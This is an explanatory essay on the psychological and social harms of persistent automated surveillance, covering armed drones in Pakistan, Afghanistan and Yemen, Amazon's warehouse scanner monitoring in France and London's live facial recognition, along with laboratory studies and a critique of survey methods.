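# Psychological and Social Harms of Persistent Automated Surveillance

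## What is persistent automated surveillance, and what counts as harm from it?

Persistent automated surveillance is the continuous or near-continuous observation of a whole group of people by machines that collect or interpret the data, whether or not anyone in the group is under suspicion. Examples include military drones that circle over villages, software that logs what employees do, and city cameras with facial recognition. Some of these systems can lead to an arrest, a dismissal or a missile strike, but people may also suffer from being watched even when no such action follows.

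Persistent automated surveillance runs all or most of the time, covers everyone within range, and uses machines for at least part of the recording and sorting. Few real systems have all of these features in full. Older kinds of surveillance usually began with a suspect, whom a detective followed for as long as the budget lasted, writing down what seemed important.

### A village, a warehouse and a high street

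During the US drone campaign in north-west Pakistan from 2004 to 2018, aircraft such as the Predator and the Reaper could stay over one district for many hours at a time. Their cameras filmed whoever was below, including the target, his neighbours and children on their way to school. People still did most of the interpretation, so the automation was mainly in the collection. Because the aircraft could also kill, drones are the hardest setting in which to isolate the effect of being watched.

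In the warehouse case, France's data protection authority, CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million in December 2023. According to CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), each worker uses a handheld scanner at every step, from shelving an item to packing it. The system stores every scan and calculates indicators from the times between them. One indicator, the "Stow Machine Gun", flagged an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, on the assumption that rushing causes errors. Another flagged any period of ten minutes or more when the scanner was idle, and a third flagged gaps of one to ten minutes. Amazon kept the results for 31 days for both permanent and temporary staff. Using technology to observe, record and analyse what employees do is called electronic performance monitoring. When software also uses the data to assign, rate, discipline or dismiss workers, it is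 called algorithmic management.

CNIL concluded that the system put workers under continuous pressure, which is a judgement about how the system works, not a measurement of anyone's stress. In December 2025, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, found the indicators lawful and cut the fine to €15 million, though it agreed that Amazon had kept too much data for too long, according to ACA-Europe's digest of European rulings, *Flash 1 2026* (2026). CNIL treated the short-gap indicator as catching any brief pause, but the court found that it covered only the minutes around scheduled breaks, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*.

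Police in Croydon, south London, fixed cameras to lampposts and other street furniture on the high street and used them for live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people passing by with a watchlist. The software finds a face in the picture, turns its features into a numerical template, and scores how closely that template resembles each one on the list. If a score is above a set threshold, the system alerts officers nearby; if there is no match, it deletes the image. Some police systems use a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The software has to measure every face it finds in order to check for people on the watchlist. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras between October 2025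 and March 2026, and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 passers-by.

Croydon fits the continuity part of the definition less well, because police switched the cameras on only when officers were present. They made 173 arrests in six months, one for every 35 minutes of scanning, which implies about 100 hours of scanning in total. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reports that the force planned permanent cameras on Oxford Street for December 2026, though permanently mounted cameras do not necessarily scan constantly.

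### What AI has changed, and how much surveillance there is

For decades most surveillance footage went unwatched because police didn't have enough people to view it. Investigators pulled the recordings from cameras near a crime and left the rest alone. French police are now drawing on footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters, Crow's Nest notes. If all of those cameras run, they record 1.9 million hours in a day, and one officer per screen would need 240,000 eight-hour shifts to view it. Software removes that limit, and it can also be used on stored material that someone recorded for another purpose. Police in England and Wales used facial recognition on stored images 252,798 times in 2024, according to POST. London's police commissioner, Mark Rowley, also plans to use AI to analyse CCTV footage, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

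Monitoring messages also used to depend on people having time to read them. A manager could open an employee's emails but could not read everyone's. A language model can scan them all and flag those that sound resentful or mention a union. People used to have some privacy because they were among thousands, and they are losing it. Experiments on whether people mind a machine reading their messages as much as a person doing so address a separate question.

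Estimates of how many people live under such surveillance depend on what one counts. For workplaces, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), from TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD, puts adoption of algorithmic management at 90% in the United States and 79% on average in the European countries surveyed. In the US, 55% of firms monitor workers' conversations. Adoption is much lower in Japan, where the OECD's own brief puts monitoring tools at 32%. These figures are shares of firms, so a company that tracks one department counts the same as one that tracks everybody.

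Surveys of workers give lower figures. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues analysed a 2024–2025 European Commission survey of more than 70,000 people across all 27 EU countries. In it, 37% said their employer tracked their working hours, 36% said it tracked when they arrived and left, and about a quarter were affected by algorithmic management, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*. These shares overstate how common persistent surveillance is, since recording when workers arrive and leave is far more limited than recording every scan. In the United States, 68% of workers report some electronic monitoring.

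Live facial recognition is smaller but growing fast. *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025) cites a consultancy's count of 13.3 million faces scanned by police in England and Wales between 2015 and September 2025, 10.3 million of them in 2024 and 2025. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces were using it. The government is paying for 40 more camera vans, which would bring the total to 50, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. A police trial in Western Australia made 900,000 scans in three months, according to *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans* (McConvey, 2026). These totals count scans, so a commuter who passes a camera van on ten mornings adds ten. Nobody seems to know how many people have been scanned. The Home Office minister Sarah Jones told Parliament in January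 2026 that the department holds no such data (Parallel Parliament, *Biometrics*, 2026).

Researchers still cite a 2018 figure of about 200 million ordinary cameras in public places in China. No comparable figure exists for drones, because armed forces do not publish how many people live under their patrols.

### Kinds of harm

Non-kinetic harm is harm that surveillance causes without anyone using physical force on the person harmed. The most familiar kind is distress, which can grow into illness. Distress includes ordinary stress and anticipatory anxiety, a lasting fear of an event that the person can neither predict nor prevent. *Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2024), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, summarised 217 public comments that the White House had requested in 2023 on digital monitoring at work. Some described stress, anxiety, depression and fear, while others described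 benefits, such as a monitor that warns of heat stress. Because people chose whether to respond, the comments are a good guide to the range of possible harms but cannot be used to estimate how common they are.

Surveillance can also change what people do. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech, searching, association or movement because they think someone may be watching. Some commenters told the White House they worried that monitoring deters workers from joining a union. Someone who avoids a union meeting may feel calm because they stayed away, and a stress questionnaire would then miss them.

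Damage to trust and social ties is harder to identify in any one person because it occurs in relationships. Employees may come to distrust their employer, or neighbours may begin to wonder who is passing on information. Surveillance does not always have such effects. In *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities*, Liang, Liu and colleagues found that higher spending on cameras in Chinese cities was associated with a stronger sense of safety among local residents, but not among migrants.

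The last kind is a loss of privacy or freedom that a person may not feel at all. In 2024 it emerged that British police forces had run facial recognition searches on the passport database, which holds images of more than 45 million people. Passport holders would not have noticed. Asking people how they feel cannot uncover a loss like this, because they may not know about the search, or may have grown up among cameras and have no other life to compare. Even a well-informed person who feels fine may have lost something, if privacy and freedom depend on what the watcher can do with the information rather than on how the person feels.

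One can reply that a loss which nobody feels, and which changes nothing in anyone's life, is at most a risk of harm. That is fairly persuasive for a face scan that the system deletes at once, but weaker for a month of scanner records, which a manager can open during a dispute. European courts have ruled on similar questions. ACA-Europe reports that in December 2025 the Czech Supreme Court upheld a citizen's right to a written apology from the state, whose law had required the storage of phone and internet traffic and location data on nearly everyone. Eleven days earlier, the Danish Supreme Court had refused compensation to people whose details were on a stolen municipal laptop. It held that fear can count as damage, but that claimants must prove it and show an objective basis for it. The cases differ in that the Czech one concerned deliberate collection by a state and an apology, and the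 Danish one a theft and money. Still, the Czech court treated the intrusion itself as the injury, while the Danish court looked for its consequences.

Evidence of a loss that people do not feel therefore has to come from what data the system collects, how long it keeps the data, who can access it, and what happens to someone who accesses it without good reason.

### How researchers tell harm from coincidence

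The kinds of harm that people do feel call for different evidence. Suppose a researcher gives a questionnaire about trauma symptoms to 200 adults in Northfield, a hypothetical village under a drone patrol, and 88 of them (44%) score above the cut-off. This result alone doesn't show that the drones caused the symptoms, because people score high for many reasons. The researcher needs a comparison group of similar people who do not live under the surveillance. In Southfield, where no drones fly, 44 of 200 adults (22%) score above the cut-off, so the drones now appear to have doubled the rate.

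But Northfield is also closer to the front line, and more of its people have lost relatives in ground fighting. The results look different when split by bereavement.

| Adults above the cut-off | Northfield (drones) | Southfield (no drones) |
|---|---|---|
| Lost a relative in ground fighting | 72 of 120 (60%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Did not | 16 of 80 (20%) | 24 of 160 (15%) |
| Everyone | 88 of 200 (44%) | 44 of 200 (22%) |

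The gap between the villages is 10 percentage points among the bereaved and 5 among everyone else. If both villages had the same share of bereaved people as the whole sample, the gap would be 7 points instead of 22. Most of the apparent effect came from the war, which had brought both the drones and the deaths. This is called confounding, where a third factor produces both the exposure and the harm and so makes them look causally linked. Splitting the sample removes only the confounders the researcher measured. If Northfield is also poorer, some of the remaining 7 points may be due to poverty.

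Those 7 points are an effect size, a measure of how large a difference or association is. Whether a difference is statistically detectable also depends on the number of people studied. With 200 people in each village, chance could easily produce a gap of 7 points. With 20,000 in each, a researcher could detect a gap of a single point, even though it is small.

Liang and colleagues adjusted for earlier crime in each city, because it could have both led officials to buy cameras and affected how safe residents felt. They report that a 10% rise in camera spending per head goes with a 0.2-unit rise in perceived safety, about a third of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), which would be a large effect for a small increase in spending. But the coefficient in their main results is 0.020 on the natural logarithm of spending. On the standard reading, a 10% rise in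 spending then goes with a rise in perceived safety of 0.020 × ln(1.1), or about 0.002 units. Unless the variables were scaled in a way the paper doesn't state, the effect is about a hundredth of the reported figure, though still statistically detectable.

Many studies report a correlation coefficient, *r*, instead of a gap between groups. Suppose the Northfield researcher also records how many hours a week each person hears drones. For each person, the researcher works out how many standard deviations the hours lie above or below the village average, does the same for the symptom score, and multiplies the two. The average of those products is *r*. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and either extreme means all the plotted points fall on one line. An *r* of 0.3 would mean that hours of drone noise account for 9% of the variation in scores, since the share is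 *r* squared. It would not show whether the noise causes the symptoms, because anxious people may notice the drones more.

A high score on a screening questionnaire means that a person may have post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). To diagnose it, a clinician has to establish that the person went through a traumatic event of the relevant kind, that the symptoms have lasted, that they disrupt daily life, and that nothing else explains them better. Suppose clinicians interview all 200 adults in Northfield and confirm PTSD in 32 of the 88 who scored above the cut-off and 4 of the 112 who scored below it. The true rate is then 18%, so a headline that gave 44% as the rate of PTSD would have more than doubled it.

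## How can being watched hurt someone when nothing else happens?

A camera or scanner doesn't physically act on anyone, so if it makes a person ill, it must do so through what they expect, feel or do. There are four plausible routes: dread of a threat they can't predict or stop, the strain of being judged, loss of control over their own actions, and uncertainty about who is watching and what will happen as a result. Most of the direct evidence comes from laboratories, where researchers decide who is exposed to what. This avoids the confounding in the Northfield example, but researchers can use only mild threats, usually for an hour or two.

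### A threat that may come at any moment

In *Transdiagnostic physiological correlates of unpredictable threat anticipation*, Carsten, Härpfer and colleagues (2026) gave electric shocks to 158 people, 116 of whom had a phobia, social anxiety disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Everyone went through safe, predictable and unpredictable conditions. In the predictable condition, a screen counted down from five to one, and a shock could come only at "one". In the unpredictable condition, a shock could come at any point in the countdown or in the pauses between countdowns. These two conditions had the same number of shocks, at a strength each person had rated 7 or 8 out of 10 for unpleasantness.

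Participants felt most anxious in the unpredictable condition and least anxious in the safe one. The researchers also played sudden bursts of noise through headphones and measured how hard participants blinked, because people blink harder when they are on guard. The blinks were also strongest in the unpredictable condition and weakest in the safe one. *Don't worry, it won't be fine* reports that earlier studies usually found the same pattern.

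A likely reason is that people in the predictable condition could relax during the pauses, when they knew nothing would happen. The unpredictable condition had no such moments, and villagers living under a circling aircraft may have few. This would fit the anticipatory anxiety that people in Pakistan and Yemen describe.

de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, varied the uncertainty by degrees. In each of 320 rounds, 45 people saw a picture of a rock and guessed whether a snake was under it. Every snake came with a painful shock to the hand. The odds changed every 26 to 38 rounds, so people had to keep learning them, and the researchers used each person's guesses to estimate what chance of a shock that person expected. If the expected chance is *p*, the uncertainty is *p* × (1 − *p*). That is 0.25 when the odds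 are even, 0.09 when a shock is 90% likely, and zero when it is certain. Stress ratings rose with this quantity, even after the researchers allowed for how many shocks a person had just received. So did the size of people's pupils and the sweating of their skin. Other things being equal, people were more stressed when they thought a shock was as likely as not than when they were nearly sure of one.

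The formula doesn't carry over directly to real surveillance because it leaves out how bad the event would be. All the shocks in the experiment were alike. If the chance of a missile strike on a given day is 1 in 1,000, the uncertainty is about 0.001, which would imply almost no stress. The result supports the claim that uncertainty adds to the stress of a given threat, but it doesn't show how much stress a rare but deadly threat causes, or how that compares with the stress of a fairly likely warning from a manager.

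### Being judged

Being watched and judged is different from merely having company. Dickerson, Mycek and Zaldivar (2008), in *Negative Social Evaluation, but Not Mere Social Presence, Elicits Cortisol Responses*, asked 89 students to give a five-minute speech on why they would be good job applicants. Some spoke alone, some in front of a panel that judged them, and some in a room where a research assistant worked at a computer and ignored them. The researchers measured the students' cortisol, a hormone that releases the body's energy reserves under threat.

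Cortisol rose only in students who faced the panel. It fell slightly in students who were alone and stayed flat in those with the assistant, even though the latter felt somewhat evaluated. They rated that feeling 4.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.2 for those facing the panel and 2.7 for those alone. Among students facing the panel, those who felt most embarrassed and self-conscious had the largest rises in cortisol. Fear increased by similar amounts in all the groups.

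A tape recorder ran in every condition, so recording by itself did not raise cortisol. But the researchers had told students that the tape was only for checking that they stayed on topic. A camera whose footage a supervisor will score is more like the panel. In interviews after a similar test, participants named both the panel and the video camera as especially stressful, according to *The Trier Social Stress Test and the Trier Social Stress Test*.

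Judgement and lack of control seem to be worse together. Dickerson and Kemeny (2004), in *Acute Stressors and Cortisol Responses*, combined 208 laboratory studies and found that cortisol rose most and recovered most slowly when people could not control a task and others could judge them badly on it. A warehouse worker with an impossible target and a score that a manager can see would be in that position. *Uncertain Drop vs. Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor* reports stronger bodily responses to an uncertain stressor than to holding a hand in ice water while being evaluated. The two tasks differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that uncertainty matters more than judgement.

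### Does a camera change what people see?

*Big brother* (Seymour, McNicoll and Koenig-Robert, 2024) tested the effect of cameras directly. The researchers recruited 54 undergraduates and had each do a visual task alone in a booth. Students in the watched group first saw a live feed of the booth on a monitor next door and signed a form agreeing to it. They then worked with one camera facing their whole body, another close to their face and a small one over the keyboard. For the other students, the researchers removed the cameras and switched off the monitor.

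The task used continuous flash suppression, a way of temporarily hiding a picture from someone who is looking at it. Mirrors send a different image to each eye. One eye gets a pattern of coloured shapes that changes ten times a second, while the other gets a photograph of a face that fades in over one second. At first the person sees only the pattern. As the pattern fades over seven seconds, the face becomes visible, and the person presses a key to show whether the face is on the left or the right. The time this takes is meant to measure how readily the visual system picks out the face.

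Each student did this 144 times. In half the photographs the eyes looked at the viewer, and in half they looked away.

| Average time to respond (seconds) | Watched | Unwatched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces looking at the viewer | 2.87 | 3.65 | 0.78 |
| Faces looking away | 3.16 | 3.93 | 0.77 |
| Striped patterns (separate experiment) | 3.81 | 3.86 | 0.05 |

The gaps for faces are about one standard deviation, which is large. The watched students also made fewer mistakes, so they were not just guessing sooner.

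The watched group might still have been trying harder because of the cameras. In that case they should have been faster with any picture, so the researchers repeated the task with 42 new people and striped patterns instead of faces. This time the watched group was only 0.05 seconds faster, and Seymour and colleagues concluded that the effect is specific to faces. That conclusion is less certain than it seems, because the confidence interval for the patterns (the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data) runs from −0.88 to 0.98 seconds and so includes a gap as large as the one for faces. The conclusion also depends on the two gaps differing from each other, and chance could easily account for the observed difference of about 0.7 seconds, since the published test statistics imply a standard error of roughly 0.45 seconds.

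Another problem with the task is that people choose when to press the key, so a quick response may mean that they saw the face sooner or that they needed less evidence before answering. Lanfranco, Stein and colleagues (2022) had described this problem two years earlier in *Gaze direction and face orientation modulate perceptual sensitivity to faces*. They instead showed faces for fixed periods and measured how accurately people located them. Accuracy was still higher for faces looking at the viewer. Nobody seems to have tried this method on people being watched by cameras.

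The paper also has some reporting errors. Its abstract gives 24 watched students and 30 controls, while its method section gives 30 watched and 24 controls. *Is surveillance changing how we see the world?* (Barratt, 2025), a summary for the British Psychological Society, uses the method section's numbers. Those are probably right, since the results describe 26 watched students, which is 30 minus the four dropped for inaccuracy. The researchers also write that they excluded anyone who scored above 39 on a measure of long-term anxiety, yet the average in both groups was 47.9. These errors don't overturn the main result, and the data are public, but they make an independent replication more desirable, and none seems to have appeared.

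Even if the effect is real, it is little evidence of harm. The watched group's anxiety score was 44.7 before the task and 44.9 after. Of the 26 watched students, 24 rated the feeling of being watched as mild, but 18 of the 24 unwatched students also reported at least a mild feeling of being watched. The exposure lasted one session, and nearly all the participants were young women at one university.

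Noticing a face three-quarters of a second sooner is an improvement on this task, not a harm. It would matter if it were a sign of alertness that wears people out, as Seymour thinks it is. In Scientific American's *How Being Watched Changes How You Think*, she describes watched people as being in "fight-or-flight mode, which is taxing on the brain". But the experiment did not measure heart rate, stress hormones or tiredness. The case for concern rests largely on a resemblance to schizophrenia, in which people with delusions of being watched are unusually sensitive to others' gaze, but this resemblance doesn't show that cameras push healthy people towards illness.

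Lost concentration is a more plausible harm. Scientific American describes an experiment in which people did worse on a memory task when pictured faces looked at them than when the faces looked away. Research reviewed by Seymour and colleagues suggests that an audience helps with simple or well-practised tasks but disrupts difficult ones. If cameras have the same effect, they may cause a trainee packer to make more mistakes without harming an experienced packer's work.

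### Losing control over one's own actions

In 1979 the sociologist Robert Karasek proposed the job demand-control model, in which work is most stressful when it demands a lot and leaves the worker little say over how to do it. Heavy demands do less harm, and can even be stimulating, when the worker has more freedom to decide.

Monitoring can affect both parts of the model, control and demands. Suppose two packers each handle 600 parcels in a shift. One works fast in the morning and slows down after lunch. The other works under software that flags every ten-minute pause. Their output is the same, but the second packer can no longer choose when to slow down, so the model predicts more strain. If a manager then uses the records to raise the target to 700, the demands increase too. Software that only counted parcels at the end of the day and let workers set their own pace would do much less harm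 through this mechanism.

Researchers study control in the laboratory by letting some people, but not others, stop an unpleasant event. Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, exposed 130 people to shocks and bursts of noise. Fifty could end each episode by working out which key to press. The other 80 had the same instructions, but their keys did nothing. The researchers matched the length of the episodes, at about 9.2 seconds on average, so the groups differed in control but not in the amount of discomfort.

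People with control felt much less helpless, but their anxiety rose about as much as everyone else's. One reason may be that their control was limited. They pressed the right key only 53% of the time and rated their control at 3.4 out of 7, compared with about 2.4 in the group whose keys did nothing. In an earlier brain-imaging experiment, *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas*, people who could shorten a shock by pressing a button showed weaker responses in brain areas that react to threat.

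In the experiment by Meier and colleagues, people who felt they had little control throughout reported more helplessness and a larger rise in depressed mood, even after the researchers accounted for whether the keys worked. The cause could run the other way, since a worsening mood may make people feel less in control.

These experiments make Karasek's model more believable, but only studies of actual jobs can test it. A key that stops a shock gives control over a threat, while the model concerns workers' control over their own work, such as a packer's choice of when to rest.

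People may also respond to a loss of control by resisting. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites research by Yost and colleagues in which electronic surveillance at work provoked reactance, an urge to resist limits on one's freedom. Employees who felt more reactance were more inclined to act against their employer's interests.

### Not knowing who is watching or what follows

In the 1780s the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison called the panopticon. Its cells stand in a ring around a central tower, from which a guard can look into any of them. The prisoners can't see the guard or one another. A prisoner never knows whether anyone is looking, so the safe course is to always behave as if someone were. One guard can control hundreds of people this way, and they would keep behaving as if watched for a while even if the tower were empty.

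The French philosopher Michel Foucault made the panopticon, a prison design, famous in *Discipline and Punish* (1975). He argued that prisoners supervise themselves because they don't know whether they are being watched, and he saw the same method in schools, factories and hospitals. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025) compares the panopticon with remote exams, in which students can't see the supervisor or tell whether one is watching through the webcam.

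Foucault used the panopticon to explain how watching people could make them obey. His argument is not evidence that being watched makes people ill. A prisoner who had fully absorbed the rules might be quite calm, because he would no longer want to do anything the guard would punish. If Foucault is right, the effects of surveillance should appear first in what people do, as chilling effects, and might never appear in how they say they feel.

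Unlike the prisoners in Bentham's panopticon, who knew the rules, people under automated monitoring may know that a machine is recording them without knowing how it will classify what they do. All 24 people interviewed for *Living Inside the Black Box* (2026), who had to wear tracking sensors, described this kind of uncertainty. They did not know which positions would register as violations, how late they could check in, or whether a lost signal would get them into trouble. Several ran experiments to find out. One stood still at the edge of the permitted area and watched whether the dot on a phone drifted outside it. Another chose a less important check-in and arrived a few minutes early, then a few minutes late. A third spent a day doing nothing but waiting for a fully charged ankle device to run down.

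These people spent time and attention learning rules that someone could have told them. But the interviews have no comparison group, and the wearers faced real penalties, so nobody can say how much of their distress came from the uncertainty rather than the penalties.

This mechanism overlaps with the stress of unpredictable shocks, but people in the shock experiments could not avoid the shocks. Someone unsure of the rules can avoid punishment by being extra careful. They may stay well inside the boundary or arrive half an hour early, and so give up more freedom than the rules require.

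### What each mechanism predicts

If a mechanism is at work in a real setting, some people should suffer more than others, and some changes should help.

| Mechanism | Harm should be greatest when | Harm should fall when |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable threat | Something serious could happen at any time | People get reliable warnings or periods of safety |
| Being judged | Someone uses the data to rate the person | Nobody evaluates individuals |
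| Loss of control | Monitoring dictates pace and method | People can choose how to work and when to stop |
| Uncertainty about the watcher and the consequences | The rules, and who sees the data, are secret | People know the purpose, limits and penalties, and believe them |

The predictions sometimes conflict. Suppose an employer that has kept its monitoring rules secret announces that any pause of more than ten minutes will bring a warning. Knowing the rule should reduce the harm from uncertainty. But the system still rates workers, so the strain of being judged should remain, and those who used to pause for fifteen minutes without worrying have lost some control. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* suggests that clearer rules could make people dislike electronic monitoring less. The mechanisms imply that clearer rules will work best where secrecy was the main problem, and poorly where the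 rules are harsh.

It is also unclear whether the harm should grow or fade with time. Dickerson and Kemeny link prolonged rises in cortisol to weaker immunity, diabetes and high blood pressure, so if each day of monitoring sets off the same response, long exposure should be worse than short. But Seymour and colleagues cite research in which people quickly got used to being monitored. If that is what usually happens, most of the distress should come in the first weeks. Finding out which pattern holds would require following the same people for months, which none of these experiments did.

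## What do people who live under armed drones report?

People in parts of Pakistan, Afghanistan and Yemen lived under armed drones for years, whereas the volunteers in the shock experiments could go home after an hour or two. Most of what outsiders know about life under the drones comes from interviews. People in all three countries describe constant fear, broken sleep and staying at home more and more. But the interviewers mostly met people through charities and personal contacts, so their work can't show how common these problems were. The one survey that scored a sample for PTSD symptoms has serious flaws.

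### Pakistan

The best-known account is *Living Under Drones* (2012), by Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law. It draws on more than 130 interviews about the US drones over North Waziristan, a tribal district on the Afghan border. Sixty-nine interviewees were from the district and had witnessed strikes or surveillance, survived a strike or lost a relative in one. The others included doctors, aid workers, journalists, lawyers and politicians.

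The researchers could not work in North Waziristan because it was dangerous and the Pakistani army kept foreigners out. Residents travelled to meet them, mostly in Islamabad or Peshawar, which took from eight hours to several days and meant passing through dozens of checkpoints. Most came with the help of the Foundation for Fundamental Rights, a Pakistani legal charity that represents drone victims, and nine of the 69 residents were its clients. The foundation and its British partner, Reprieve, paid most people's travel costs, but nobody received money for an interview. Nearly all of the 69 were men, because custom and the dangers of the road kept women from travelling.

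Reprieve had also proposed the research to Stanford. The two universities designed the study and wrote it up independently, but one of its authors was working for Reprieve as a lawyer when she described the findings in *Living with death by drone* in the Los Angeles Times about a week after publication. A more basic problem is that this way of finding people favours those who have suffered most, because someone who had grown used to the drones had little reason to spend two days travelling for an interview.

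Those who did come described constant fear. A Pakistani psychiatrist who had treated people from Waziristan called it anticipatory anxiety. His patients kept wondering when the next attack would come, and ran for shelter when they heard a drone. A taxi driver who had survived two missiles said he expected to be hit whether he was driving, working on a farm or playing cards. Many said the worst part was having no way to make themselves safer. These accounts fit two of the mechanisms from the laboratory, unpredictable threat and lack of control. People who had never been hit were afraid too. One mother who had never seen a strike hid under her scarf and covered her ears when a drone passed over.

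The drones were audible at night. One father compared them to a mosquito that he could hear even when he couldn't see it. A labourer injured by shrapnel in 2011 said he couldn't sleep when he heard them, so he turned on the light and sat looking at it. His medicine soothed him for only half an hour. Psychiatrists told the researchers about patients with PTSD, and about others who complained of headaches or vomiting and mentioned drones only when asked about their past. These were clinical diagnoses, but the doctors saw only people who sought treatment, and some of their patients had been through far more than surveillance, including a woman with shaking fits who had watched a missile destroy the house next door.

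People also changed how they lived, usually in response to earlier strikes. In March 2011 a strike killed about 40 people at a jirga, an assembly at which Pashtun elders settle disputes. Two men whose fathers died there said that people no longer dared to meet, so disputes went unresolved. Strikes had hit mourners, and several people said they had stopped going to funerals. Second strikes on the same site had killed rescuers, and neighbours now waited half an hour or more before going near a bombed house. A 2006 strike on a religious school in Bajaur, another tribal district, had reportedly killed more than 80 people, 69 of them children, and some parents kept their children home from school.

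These precautions were reasonable because the US attacked people based on their behaviour, without knowing their names, in what it called signature strikes. Residents had to guess which behaviour looked suspicious from the air. A teenager who had lost both legs in a strike said it was unsafe for more than two people to sit together outside.

The fear also damaged trust. Many people believed that paid informants were hiding small tracking chips in houses and cars to guide the missiles, and that some used the chips to settle feuds. The researchers could not confirm that the chips existed, but the belief was harmful either way. One man said his village no longer let strangers wander freely, and the Los Angeles Times article describes people reluctant to invite their neighbours in.

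It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the drones. Virtually everyone who described a decline in community life said it began with the drone campaign. This is some evidence that the drones were responsible, since these people had lived through other troubles and could compare. But they knew that the researchers had come to ask about drones, and there was also Taliban violence and fighting with the Pakistani army in the same years. Children also stayed home because armed groups had blown up schools. Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law themselves note that the effects resemble those in other war zones.

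Some support comes from David Rohde, an American journalist whom the Taliban held hostage in the region for months and whom no charity had recruited as a witness. He called the drones terrifying and wrote that their distant buzz was a constant reminder of death. He was probably in more danger than most villagers, because he was living among the people the drones targeted. Farooq's later book chapter, also titled *Living Under Drones*, drew on a larger sample, with surveys of 400 tribesmen as well as interviews.

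### Afghanistan

Edney-Browne (2020) interviewed 29 Afghans in Kabul and Greece in 2017 for *The Drone Interface*. They came from eight provinces where US drones operated, and only two were women. The interviews were open-ended, so people chose what to talk about, and much of what they described was small and practical.

In one village in Wardak province, farmers share an irrigation pipe and draw lots for turns, some of which fall at night. A farmer called Mohammed said if he heard a drone during a night turn, he switched off his torch and went home. The water then ran to waste, and his wheat dried out before his next turn. Another farmer in the village said the military assumed anyone with a torch was a fighter.

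The same caution made people lonelier. A farmer whose brother had died in a drone attack said it had been the custom to stay overnight with a grieving family, but people now felt too uneasy to do so. A 21-year-old teacher and his friends no longer sat joking until late on summer evenings, and he compared his life to being in a large prison. Unlike some of the Waziris, people here still held funerals and weddings, but they fed the guests quickly and kept the events short. One man drove to relatives in Kabul because he had not slept for several nights.

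Edney-Browne argues that people came to see themselves through the eyes of the drone crew and so lost part of their sense of who they were. This resembles Foucault's claim that prisoners end up supervising themselves. People in the interviews clearly did consider how their actions would look from above, but this is much weaker evidence that their sense of self changed. A man who switches off his torch may do so only to avoid being killed, without thinking any less of himself. His position is closer to that of the people with tracking sensors, except that a mistake could kill him.

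One complaint was mainly about privacy. Wahab, aged 21, said his family was ashamed that aircraft could record their private moments and see the women of the household. They closed the curtains, though they thought it was useless. The worry had some basis. Edney-Browne also interviewed five veterans of the US drone programme, and one described watching people relieve themselves in fields at night, have sex and mourn at funerals. Some Afghans had also heard exaggerated claims about the cameras, for instance that they could see things an inch across. It would take evidence from unarmed drones to show whether such watching would do much damage without the threat of attack.

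### Yemen

*Traumatising Skies* (2015), a report by the Swiss-based human rights organisation Alkarama, tried to measure the harm. Between July and September 2014, Alkarama surveyed 100 adults, half of them women, and 27 children in Qawl and Al Sirin, two villages south-east of Yemen's capital, Sana'a. Some of the people surveyed had lost an immediate relative to a drone strike.

The adults answered yes or no to a list of symptoms taken from the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. Alkarama classed 72 adults as having "many symptoms" (ten or more yeses), 27 as "PTSD likely" (four to nine) and one as having "few symptoms" (one to three). The children answered a separate questionnaire, and Alkarama gave no overall score for them.

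| Answered yes | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid that a drone attack might harm them, their family or their community | 92% | 96% |
| Trouble sleeping | 83% | 67% |
| Easily startled | 75% | 74% |

Among the adults, 97% also reported repeated distressing memories or dreams, and 94% said they acted or felt as if an attack were happening again. Among the children, 85% had much less interest in things they used to do. A nine-year-old whose father had died in a strike would sleep only in his older brother's lap.

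These figures would mean that 99 of the 100 adults probably had PTSD, but the scoring makes that hard to accept. The edition of the diagnostic manual that Alkarama used requires a traumatic event and at least one symptom of reliving it, three of avoidance or numbness, and two of being on edge. The questionnaire prints these minimums above each group of questions, but Alkarama ignored them and counted any four yes answers as a likely case. A farmer who slept badly, lost his temper, couldn't concentrate and felt on guard would count as a likely case even if he had never been near an attack.

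The low cut-off matters less for the 72 adults who said yes at least ten times. But a yes could mean anything from one bad night a month to no proper sleep for a year, and the adult form did not ask how long the symptoms had lasted. It is also unclear which answers counted towards the ten, because the form has 15 questions on PTSD and another eight on depression and the use of alcohol, drugs and khat, a stimulant leaf.

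The order of the questions probably raised the numbers too. Before asking about symptoms, interviewers explained what a drone was and asked whether the person was afraid of a drone attack and whether one had killed or badly injured a close relative. By then, someone who had slept badly for years because of debt would have been thinking about drones. There is also reason to doubt the 94% who said they relived an attack, because the figure was about as high among people who had not been through one. Some of them may have been describing fear of a future attack, or just agreeing with the interviewer.

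Alkarama also wrote that it was "trying to show" that fear of drones was intense enough to cause PTSD and so amounted to inhumane treatment. A group that represented drone victims helped with the fieldwork. None of this means that anyone invented answers, but interviewers with a known aim can easily influence answers to yes/no questions they read aloud, and Alkarama did not have clinicians re-interview any respondents to check their answers.

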